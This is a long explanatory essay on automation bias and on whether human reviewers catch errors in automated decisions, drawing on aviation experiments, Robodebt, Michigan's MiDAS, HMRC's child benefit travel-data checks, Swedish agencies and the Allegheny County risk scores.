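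Woods had criticised this division of labour two years earlier in *Cognitive Technologies*. He described a person who gathers data for a machine and then filters out its bad answers. The person is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject what the machine produces. Someone who overrides a correct answer may be blamed, so they may stop overriding the machine even when it is wrong. Filtering also takes expertise, which can fade without practice.

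A person can guard against these errors by solving the problem independently and then comparing answers, but this saves no work. Even a partial answer can be hard to use. Woods quotes an account of a circuit-design program that leaves five wires for an engineer to connect. The engineer does not know why the program placed the other parts as it did, and has to rethink the whole design. In the workload model, this residual case looks small but has a very high reconstruction time.

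### How often people follow a faulty aid

Experiments on automation bias measure how often people miss an event because an aid did not alert them to it, or take a wrong action because the aid recommended it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a symbol aligned with a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

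Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong directions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The unaided figure in the third row was calculated from the totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
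|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce. Unaided students missed 3% of the same events, so the events were not hard to notice. Aided students followed 65% of the aid's wrong directions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

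The aid still improved performance overall because it was right so often. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, report that people without an aid outperformed those with one on a monitoring task. In the NASA report, people without the aid did better on the events it got wrong, but not across all 100 events.

These figures give a rough idea of how reliable the aid needed to be. It raised the chance of a correct response by about 0.13 on the events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 0.52 on the others. If $f$ is the share of events on which the aid fails, it improves overall performance when

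$$0.13(1-f) > 0.52f,$$

or when $f$ is below about 20%. This assumes that people would respond in the same way to a less reliable aid, although they would probably check it more. It also counts every error equally. If missing an event that the aid overlooks does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the aid has to be far more reliable to be worth having.

Students with and without the aid rated the tasks as equally difficult and reported the same effort. The aided students were no better at tracking the target, so they did not appear to use the time they saved on monitoring to improve their other work.

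On average, students underestimated the aid, judging its directions to be right about 82% of the time when they were right 94% of the time. Students who believed the aid was meant to take over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed it made them more accurate. The report also states that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but its correlations suggest the opposite. Students who thought the aid was wrong more often tended to follow fewer of its wrong directions (r = −0.44).

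### Partners, warnings and experience

In another experiment, Skitka tested whether a second person would be an effective safeguard. In it, 48 students worked alone with the aid and 96 worked in pairs. The second member of each pair helped to monitor the display while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties.

Students working in pairs made as many errors as those working alone. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directions. Adding the word "Verify" to each direction did not reduce errors either. People may stop noticing a prompt that appears with every message, especially since it does not show which messages are wrong.

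Training had a limited effect. Students who had learned about these two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after being told they must verify the aid. But the training did not reduce the number of events they missed. This makes sense because people can check a specific direction, but they have to keep watching everything to catch an unannounced event.

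Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of computerised aircraft simulated flights that included faulty automation. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This is also a problem for accident investigators, because an operator may sincerely report having checked information that did not exist.

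Pilots' accounts of what they would do can also be unreliable. In a simulator, all the pilots followed a false automated alert to shut down an engine, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle. Air traffic controllers have made the corresponding error of omission. In a 2005 simulation, experienced controllers had an aid that identified conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed, far fewer of them noticed a conflict than when controllers worked without it.

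Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations from an AI system also made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the system. In aviation, however, one study found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Experience may help people recognise a wrong answer, but it can also mean they have seen the automation be right many more times, so it cannot be the only protection against bad advice.

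### Letting the person answer first

In a critiquing system, the person solves the problem and the computer checks the work. People therefore form their own view of the case before they see the computer's output, which reverses the order that caused trouble in the flight-planning experiment.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critiquing system with medical technologists, who identify antibodies in patients' blood so that hospitals can choose compatible blood for transfusions. Across four cases, the group that had the system misdiagnosed much less often than the group with no decision support (p < .000005).

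One of the four cases was partly beyond the computer's knowledge. Technologists with the system tended to do better even on that case, although Guerlain and colleagues describe this only as a trend. The trend is encouraging because the main worry about a brittle system is that it will make people worse on such cases. Guerlain and colleagues suggest that people doing the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's comments, and receive each comment at the step it applies to.

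An example shows why this order might limit the damage. Suppose technologists misdiagnose 20% of unfamiliar cases, and a computer knows nothing useful about those cases. If a critiquing system makes no comment, the error rate stays at 20%. If an advisory system instead gives a wrong answer every time, and people follow it in 40% of cases and otherwise perform as usual, the error rate is

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 52\%.$$

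The example depends on technologists staying as careful as before. They might instead take the critiquing system's silence as approval, just as Skitka's students took the aid's silence to mean that nothing had happened. A system with faulty knowledge might also criticise a correct answer and lead someone to change it. The experiment does not settle how critiquing compares with advice, because nobody in it received ready-made answers from a computer.

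Critiquing also forgoes most of the labour savings that automation could provide. The person still has to decide every case and then deal with the computer's comments, so critiquing suits work where errors have serious consequences and people have time to do the task. It would not have helped the sketching pilots find an efficient route quickly unless the system could also show them that a much shorter one existed.

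### Showing the system's confidence

Another remedy is to keep the advice but show the system's confidence in each recommendation, because knowing that a system is right 80% of the time does not help an operator decide which 20% to reject.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft and help the pilot respond. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw its confidence, updated continuously.

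Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. The display therefore seems to have helped pilots recover from mistakes as well as avoid them. Recovery probably depends on how soon pilots can see the results of a decision. An iced aircraft responds to the controls at once, but a pilot who chooses a route between two storms may not discover a mistake until much later.

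Confidence information can lead pilots to reject correct advice, because some low-confidence advice is right. Suppose an aid gives 100 low-confidence recommendations, of which 30 are right. A pilot who rejects them all avoids 70 wrong recommendations but loses 30 good ones. If 60 are right, as the lower confidence label implied in the vehicle-management task, rejecting them all loses 60 good recommendations to avoid 40 bad ones. That would be worthwhile only if following a bad recommendation did more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Even then, rejecting the advice helps only if the pilot can find a better answer without it.

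A more basic limitation is that confidence may stay high on unfamiliar cases beyond the system's competence, as in the worn-bearing example. The flight-planning software would have had the same problem. Because it treated the forecast as certain, it would not have reported low confidence in a route that the forecast showed to be clear. McGuirl and Sarter show that pilots can use good confidence information, but a designer still has to make sure that confidence falls where the system becomes unreliable.

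### Describing the problem instead of recommending an action

A system can also help without telling the operator what to do. In another icing experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had a status display that described the icing problem, nine had a command display that recommended a response, and nine had neither. Accurate information from either display helped. Pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, and the harm was greatest with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing.

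With a status display, the pilot still has to choose the action and may notice that the diagnosis does not match the aircraft's behaviour. However, the groups were small. Withholding recommendations also has a drawback, since the students in Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle experiment did better with them. It makes most sense where wrong advice could be catastrophic and the operator has the skill and time to choose.

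Layton and colleagues propose a compromise for flight planning, in which the computer finds the best route on each side of a storm and the pilot chooses between them. In their third case, the pilot would have had to compare the eastern and western routes side by side. They also suggest a warning when a route comes too close to a developing storm, or a rule that stops the computer from suggesting such routes. They did not test these ideas, and they warn that pilots might consider only the routes the computer suggests and miss a better one. Comparing two routes would also help little if both relied on the same mistaken forecast.

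## Benefit and tax systems that treat irregular cases as regular

The facts that would show a benefit decision to be wrong are often in the claimant's payslips or memory, so staff cannot check it as easily as a pilot can check a suggested route against a weather map. If an agency acts on an automated result without asking the claimant, the claimant has to discover and prove any mistake.

Agencies often lack the exact fact the law requires, so they use a record that usually matches it. They can estimate a fortnight's income from a year's, or treat a flight abroad with no recorded return as emigration. Such a rule may be right for most claimants but badly wrong for people with seasonal jobs or unusual journeys. The system still issues decisions for those people by treating them like most other claimants.

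### How averaging creates a false debt

Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The Robodebt scheme compared these reports with tax office records of their yearly income. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the Department of Human Services divided the yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt when the result differed from what the person had reported.

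Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. Someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. On those earnings, the benefit would be only

$$600 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 150) = 175.$$

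The claimant therefore appears to have received A$425 too much every fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, but owes nothing. The table compares this person with someone who earns the same amount steadily. All the figures are invented.

| | Earns steadily all year | Works for half the year, then claims |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Actual earnings per fortnight on benefit | A$1,000 | None |
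| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$175 | A$600 |
| Benefit calculated from the average | A$175 | A$175 |
| False debt after 13 fortnights | None | A$5,525 |

Let $y_i$ be a person's true earnings in fortnight $i$, $\bar{y}$ the yearly average, and $B$ the rule that converts earnings into benefit. For someone who reported everything correctly, the false debt is

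$$\sum_{i \text{ on benefit}} \left[B(y_i) - B(\bar{y})\right].$$

The error is zero if earnings never change. It can be negative in some fortnights, but it tends to go against claimants, because people usually claim benefit when they are earning less than their average for the year.

The benefit system also encouraged irregular earnings. Austaxpolicy describes credits that let people on benefits keep more of their payments when they took part-time or casual work. A claimant who used these credits as intended was more likely to have the kind of income that averaging misrepresents.

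### Robodebt at full scale

Services Australia, which now administers the payments involved, says the Robodebt programme ran from early 2015, when it began as a pilot, to late 2019. The agency acknowledges that some of the programme's debts were calculated from averaged income. Officials had compared tax and benefit records before the pilot, but staff investigated the differences. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's summary of the public inquiry, puts that earlier workload at about 20,000 files a year.

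Self-Employed Australia reproduces the inquiry's account of how Robodebt changed debt assessment. Compliance officers used to examine the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, use legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the department could act on tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. It gave recipients a gross income figure for a period that might not match the time they had worked. If they did not supply details that contradicted the figure, the system would raise a debt and possibly add a 10% penalty.

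According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, the department issued 20,000 notices a week at the peak in 2017, without explaining how it had calculated the debts. Staff had previously reviewed that many in a year. The department could issue so many because staff had stopped doing most of the investigation. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

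*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Information Age puts the number of people who received notices at 526,000. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. According to the Greens' page, the suggested savings were A$1.5 billion, but the inquiry concluded that the scheme had a net cost of A$565 million.

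Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's final report as calling Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". The inquiry report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes income averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable".

Some people outside the department had seen the problem early. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. These decisions could correct individual debts, but the same calculation kept producing new ones. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance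 decisions. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems with new programmes.

Claimants did much of the work of correcting errors, and the department made it harder. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* explains that people had to produce evidence of earnings from many years earlier, although they had been told to keep it for only six months. The department sent important letters to old addresses, and the website where people had to challenge their debts had persistent faults.

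### Michigan and the missing weekly wages

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake over a shorter period. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. The agency checked people's weekly claims against employers' quarterly wage reports.

Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then claims benefits for the other eight. If the agency spreads the wages evenly across the quarter, the person appears to have earned $500 every week, and eight truthful claims look false. MiDAS could then treat the difference as fraud, although a wage record cannot show whether the person intended to deceive the agency.

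The first state review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), found that 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong. The most complete figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers findings made between October 2013 and August 2015 that people had not appealed.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
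|---|---|---|
| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Across the two groups, the state reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%. The groups may have differed from the start, so the gap in their reversal rates does not show how many errors the investigators prevented.

A reversed fraud finding also does not necessarily mean that the person was entitled to the money. According to the agency's final account, most of the people concerned had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, the person had not earned the reported wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. By contrast, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim review, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), traced 72% of reversals to averaged wages.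 But it covered only 14,454 cases, all with some staff involvement, so its breakdown may not apply to the cases that the program decided alone.

The claimant knew which weeks they had worked, and the employer's payroll might have shown this too, but the agency had only the quarterly wage total. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's auditor wanted the agency to explain its accusations better. A claimant who does not know that an accusation is based on averaged wages cannot easily see that a list of the weeks they worked would answer it.

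At first, claimants had to appeal to get an error corrected. The state then had its staff recheck the other cases, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 15% of the reversals in the interim review, staff had obtained new information by contacting the claimant. The agency could have contacted claimants before accusing them, which would have avoided some of the later work.

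### Child benefit and journeys home

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families in the UK. Claimants generally have to live there, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, examines HMRC's attempt to find claimants who had emigrated without telling it.

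The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, matched child benefit claims with passenger details that airlines submit before a flight. If the records suggested that a claimant had been abroad for at least 12 weeks, it passed the name to HMRC, which suspended payment and asked for proof of residence. This rule correctly identifies people who fly abroad and stay there, but it also wrongly flags people who cancel the trip, come home by ferry or train, or fly from Belfast and return through Dublin and across the land border.

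The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one case in which a family had not travelled because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Some errors involved ordinary journeys. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that a father took his family to Vienna for five days, flying both ways through Heathrow. About two years later, HMRC told him it had no record of his return.

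HMRC knew that the travel data were incomplete. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) tax records for signs that the claimant was still employed in the UK. This removed 13% of the cases investigated. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, those staff were not available. HMRC considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

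Two other changes made matters worse. The matching now covered five years of possible absences instead of one, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the expansion began. Claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a form with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments. But the data match selected the claims, and staff no longer had the check of pay records to help them recognise a bad match. Having staff suspend the payments therefore did little to make up for the journeys missing from the data.

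By April 2026, HMRC had classified the 23,794 suspended claims as follows.

| Outcome | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Restored after a check of pay records | 5,327 | 22% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

The missing pay check explains only part of the problem. Excluding the 5,327 claims that a simplified check later removed, about 49% were ineligible, compared with 61% of the enquiries in the pilot. HMRC attributes the difference between the two stages to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which could have let some ineligible people through. The longer search period may also have produced more bad matches, and the audit does not separate these effects.

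HMRC's own counts also changed. The Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, cites HMRC as reporting in January 2026 that it had reinstated over 70% of the initial cases. Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises a letter from two months later, in which HMRC corrected recording errors and put the number of eligible claimants at 13,700 out of 23,800, or about 58%.

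### Who did the work of correcting the suspensions

Claimants could see immediately that a suspension was wrong, but HMRC had few ways of learning this from them. It had no targets for claimants' experience, and its complaint figures did not rise. Telephone calls were a better signal. Staff handled 132 in the week of 15 September 2025 and 2,798 in the week of 20 October. Calls rose from 4% to 13% of the number of open enquiries, which suggests that the scheme's growth was not the only cause of the increase.

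Claimants had a month to send evidence, such as return tickets, bank statements, and letters from a school and a doctor. From late October, HMRC took back some of this work by checking pay records itself and accepting confirmation by telephone. It handled over 22,500 calls between August and February. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each.

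The earlier workload model counts only staff time, so it would treat work passed to claimants as a saving. Suppose each of the 8,829 people confirmed eligible after an enquiry spent three hours on calls and paperwork, or about 26,500 hours in total. If each of the 22,500 calls took staff 15 minutes, staff would have spent about 5,600 hours on them. These times are invented, but they show how an agency can save its own time and still increase the total amount of work.

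HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now checks pay records first, includes sea and rail journeys, and excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland. It also gives claimants at least a month to respond before suspending payment. The first three changes should reduce the number of eligible people it contacts, and the response period reduces the harm to those it still contacts by mistake.

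The scheme found many incorrect payments. HMRC estimates that the first expansion saved £60 million, and it argued that checking selected claimants was less burdensome than asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility. This is a reasonable argument for using travel data to decide which claimants to ask about their eligibility, but a much weaker one for stopping payments before asking them.

### Sweden's cases for caseworkers

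Automation can also leave irregular cases to staff. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) surveyed 13 agencies that made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. They fully automated 121 million of these (82%). Their systems applied fixed rules, and none of the agencies used AI to make the decisions.

The full Swedish report, Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), explains how a case reaches a caseworker. The system runs a series of checks and decides any case that passes them all. If a case fails any check, it goes to a caseworker, who either decides it or fixes the problem and returns it to the system. The system then runs the checks again, so the case may come back to a caseworker if something else is wrong.

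| | Decisions in 2019 | Decided automatically | Examples of cases sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit | 3.3 million | 56% | Unclear whether Swedish social insurance covers the parent; both parents claim for the same day |
| Personal income tax | 6.7 million | 89.7% | Errors on the form; written comments; returns selected as risky |
| Learner driver's permits | 353,000 | 56% | Some medical diagnoses; an entry in a crime register; an unreadable paper form |

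The parental benefit system can approve a claim automatically, but only staff can refuse one, even in part. A parent with an unusual case may have to wait. In 2019, decisions took an average of 8.3 days overall and 3.1 days when automatic, which implies about 15 days for the cases that staff decided. Even so, 94% of applicants received a decision within 30 days, up from 88% before automation.

The Swedish Tax Agency automated almost nine-tenths of returns but still used the equivalent of 340 full-time employees in 2019 to deal with form errors and written comments. It estimated that paper returns had five times as many form errors as electronic ones, because its online form blocks some mistakes before people can submit them. Blocking mistakes this way leaves fewer cases for staff without treating doubtful cases as regular.

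The auditors found that decisions had become faster without costing more to administer, but they could attribute lower costs to automation only for parental benefit. Staff at the three agencies believed that automation had made decisions about similar people more consistent, although nobody had measured this.

### Errors that pass the checks

A case can be irregular without failing a check. In 2016, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency examined 1,000 randomly selected parental benefit cases and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days it had paid for. The errors favoured claimants, and the agency's main concern was parents who claimed for days when they were working.

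The agency had planned more manual checks since automating the benefit in 2014, but by October 2020 it had not made them permanent. It also told caseworkers to deal only with the problem the system had flagged and, if they suspected another error, to leave it and trust the system to send the case back. This makes treatment more uniform but prevents an experienced caseworker from catching an irregularity that the programmers missed.

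None of the three agencies had found a programming error in the processes the auditors examined, but they rarely checked fully automatic decisions afterwards, so errors could have gone unnoticed. The Transport Agency stopped sampling these decisions in 2018, after never finding an error that way. The Tax Agency's random checks excluded returns that taxpayers had approved without changes. The Social Insurance Agency removed automatic decisions from its regular checks in 2020, before introducing a replacement.

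Twelve of the 13 agencies in the wider survey had discovered wrong automatic decisions. Almost as many agencies mentioned hearing about errors from the public or caseworkers as mentioned finding them through their own follow-up. The public is a poor safeguard against overpayments because people have little reason to report a mistake in their favour and may not know about it.

A later Swedish programme shows that a government may knowingly accept such errors. According to *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023), a report on compensation for employers' sick-pay costs, the decisions were almost entirely automatic. The government knew that automation would increase the risk of incorrect payments, and employers' data contained many errors even before the benefit began.

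German tax law addresses part of this problem by letting taxpayers and officials, as well as the system, identify unusual cases. Since 2017, the Fiscal Code has allowed fully automatic tax assessments unless there is a reason for an official to examine the return. Taxpayers can create such a reason by explaining their circumstances in a free-text field. The Code also requires risk-management systems to send a sufficient number of randomly selected returns to officials, who can select others themselves.

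Random selection matters because risk rules find only the problems somebody has anticipated. If officials examine 1,000 random returns and find 20 errors, they can estimate an error rate of about 2% among all returns. If they find 20 errors in 1,000 returns selected as risky, they can infer little about the returns that passed. The free-text field also helps by letting taxpayers report, before they receive a decision, that their case is unusual.

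### What wider coverage would not have cured

Better data would have prevented many of the errors in Australia, Michigan and the UK, although other faults would have remained. Fortnightly earnings would have made averaging unnecessary, weekly wages would have shown when people worked, and complete travel records would have included more journeys home. These errors were faults of coverage, because the systems lacked the information to decide irregular cases correctly.

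Robodebt was also unlawful. In 2019, Australia's Federal Court ordered, with the government's consent, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. This applies even where the average is right, so a higher accuracy rate would not have made the method lawful. Suppose the steady earner in the example had reported only A$500 a fortnight. Averaging would have calculated the debt correctly, but the department would still have needed other evidence before demanding the money.

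An automated system can also begin to make unlawful decisions when the law changes and the system does not, even if it applies the old rule correctly in every case. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a 2025 investigation by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, examines an automated system that can suspend or cancel job seekers' payments. Parliament had changed the law, but the responsible department did not update its policies, processes and systems, and took a long time to discover this. The department paused the affected cancellations in September 2024.

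A separate factor, the burden of proof, determines who loses when evidence is missing. Michigan changed who bore it, so the same information could lead to opposite outcomes. When the agency had only quarterly wages, it originally counted the missing weekly figures against the claimant. During the later review, it reversed the fraud finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do.

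Suppose an agency asks 1,000 people to prove their eligibility, 600 of them are eligible, and 10% of those 600 never reply because they are ill or have moved. If the agency treats silence as proof of ineligibility, 60 eligible people lose their payments. Better data might reduce the number of eligible people asked to 300 and the wrongful losses to 30. But for each eligible person still asked, the demand is just as difficult to meet and the penalty for silence is the same.

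Counting non-responses as ineligible can also make a system look more accurate than it is. HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond, so its count of ineligible claimants may include eligible people who never answered. The telephone confirmations could have caused the opposite error, with ineligible people counted as eligible. The 38% figure therefore partly reflects how HMRC handled missing evidence.

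If the agency bears the burden of proof instead of the claimant, more ineligible people will keep their payments while it investigates, and the investigations will take staff time. A government can reasonably ask claimants for facts that only they know. The request is fairer if it comes before the penalty and when people could realistically still have the evidence.

The Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations of how automated decisions work, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. These measures would help claimants do the checking that systems like Robodebt pass to them. If a notice had shown A$26,000 divided by 26, someone who had worked for half the year could have spotted the mistake at once. But unless the burden of proof also changed, that person would still have had to find their old payslips.

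## Can staff who review automated decisions catch the errors?

Agencies often defend an automated system by saying that staff review its results, as HMRC did when it said that people had suspended the child benefit payments. Review protects claimants only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong result and change it. The reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the system, access to the system's reasons, enough time, and the authority to overrule the result.

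If a reviewer sees only the data the system used, a mistake in those data will look like a fact about the claimant. A reviewer who also sees the system's reasons can tell which other evidence to look for. For example, someone who sees that a program divided a year's wages by 26 knows to ask for payslips.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives a similar list, taken from research by Sterz and colleagues. It adds that reviewers need "fitting intentions", meaning they try to prevent harm, and it treats time as something their employer must provide.

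Either an opaque system or a long queue can take away all four conditions.

| What the reviewer needs | How opacity removes it | How a long queue removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | The screen shows a summary, with no way to open the original records | Staff have no time to open the records |
| The system's reasons | The system gives only a result | Staff stop reading the explanations |
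| Time | Staff have to reconstruct the calculation | Each extra case takes time from the others |
| Authority to overrule | Staff cannot justify an override to a manager | Managers discourage overrides because they slow the work |

A longer queue does more damage than it might seem. Suppose a reviewer has $T$ minutes for $n$ cases, a quick look takes $a$ minutes, and a full check takes $b$ minutes. If every case gets at least a quick look, the number of full checks is

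$$k = \frac{T - na}{b - a}.$$

If a reviewer has 450 minutes a day and gives each case either a one-minute look or an 11-minute full check, the reviewer can fully check 30 of 150 cases (20%). With 300 cases, the quick looks take up more of the day, and the reviewer can fully check only 15 (5%). With 450 cases, no time is left for full checks, although the agency can still say that a person looked at every case.

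### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did when a fault corrupted some of the risk scores meant to guide them. The staff were call screeners, who hear allegations of abuse or neglect on the county's hotline and decide whether a social worker should investigate. From August 2016, a program gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. The program predicted whether each child would be removed from home or become the subject of another call, and displayed the highest score for any child in the case.

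If the score for removal was 18 or more, the program labelled the investigation mandatory. A screener could still decide not to investigate, but needed a supervisor's approval.

The fault made some database queries return zero instead of information about the people in the case, so the program scored some families as lower risk than it should have. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart. Some smaller differences arose because information about a case, such as who the alleged perpetrator is, can change over time.

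| Score the screener saw | Recalculated score | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| 11–15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Mandatory investigation | Any | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation | Below the mandatory level | 57% |

The screeners investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the program was introduced, but they chose different ones, so they had not simply ignored it. Among cases that the recalculated scores put at the mandatory level, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. That share was about the same whatever score the screener had seen, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

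Social workers' findings on their visits also support the screeners' judgement. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the cases that the program had wrongly labelled mandatory. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no such clear correction of overestimates. This may be because a worrying call gives a screener stronger grounds to act than an unremarkable call gives for dismissing a high score. Needing a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged some overrides.

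### What else the screeners could see

The screeners had information from the call, which the program did not use. They could also open the county's records, which still held the correct family history when the program's copy contained zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and the time to use it were key reasons for the result. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Staff who joined later might not read the records as well, but the study could not test this.

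Skitka's students also had independent evidence and still missed many events. But they had to keep checking their gauges while doing another task, whereas the screeners could hardly avoid hearing the allegation. Reviewers will probably catch more errors if they encounter the evidence in their normal work than if they must remember to look for it.

The screeners may not have realised that any particular score was wrong, and may have given weight to the same family history that the recalculated score reflects. This would still protect children from a fault in the program, but not from a mistake in the county's records, because the screener and the program would both be using the same false information. Although screeners made better decisions than the faulty scores suggested, their corrections do not seem to have exposed the fault, which was discovered only some time after the program's launch.

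The program showed a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have helped screeners find the fault, since a screener could have noticed a zero beside a family with a long history. But screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment that gives this worry some support. The 220 clinicians in it chose antidepressants less accurately when a program gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. A list of inputs is safest when each input links to the record it came from.

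### Advice that matches a stereotype

Reviewers may also correct errors for some people more than for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence* that research on AI in government should take such biases seriously. They had earlier tested two such biases in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction about each teacher's performance, which contradicted other evidence they had. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

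In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the study found no automation bias. This is a narrower test than Skitka's because everyone received advice. Comparing the two groups would not have shown whether participants followed both the algorithm and the expert too readily.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

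Such selective agreement could make a system's results less fair even if its errors were evenly spread across groups. Suppose a program wrongly gives low ratings to 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority. If reviewers correct 60 of the first group and 40 of the second, 40 majority teachers and 60 minority teachers keep a wrong rating.

A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, using a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants could also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, so it remains unclear how common the bias is among working officials.

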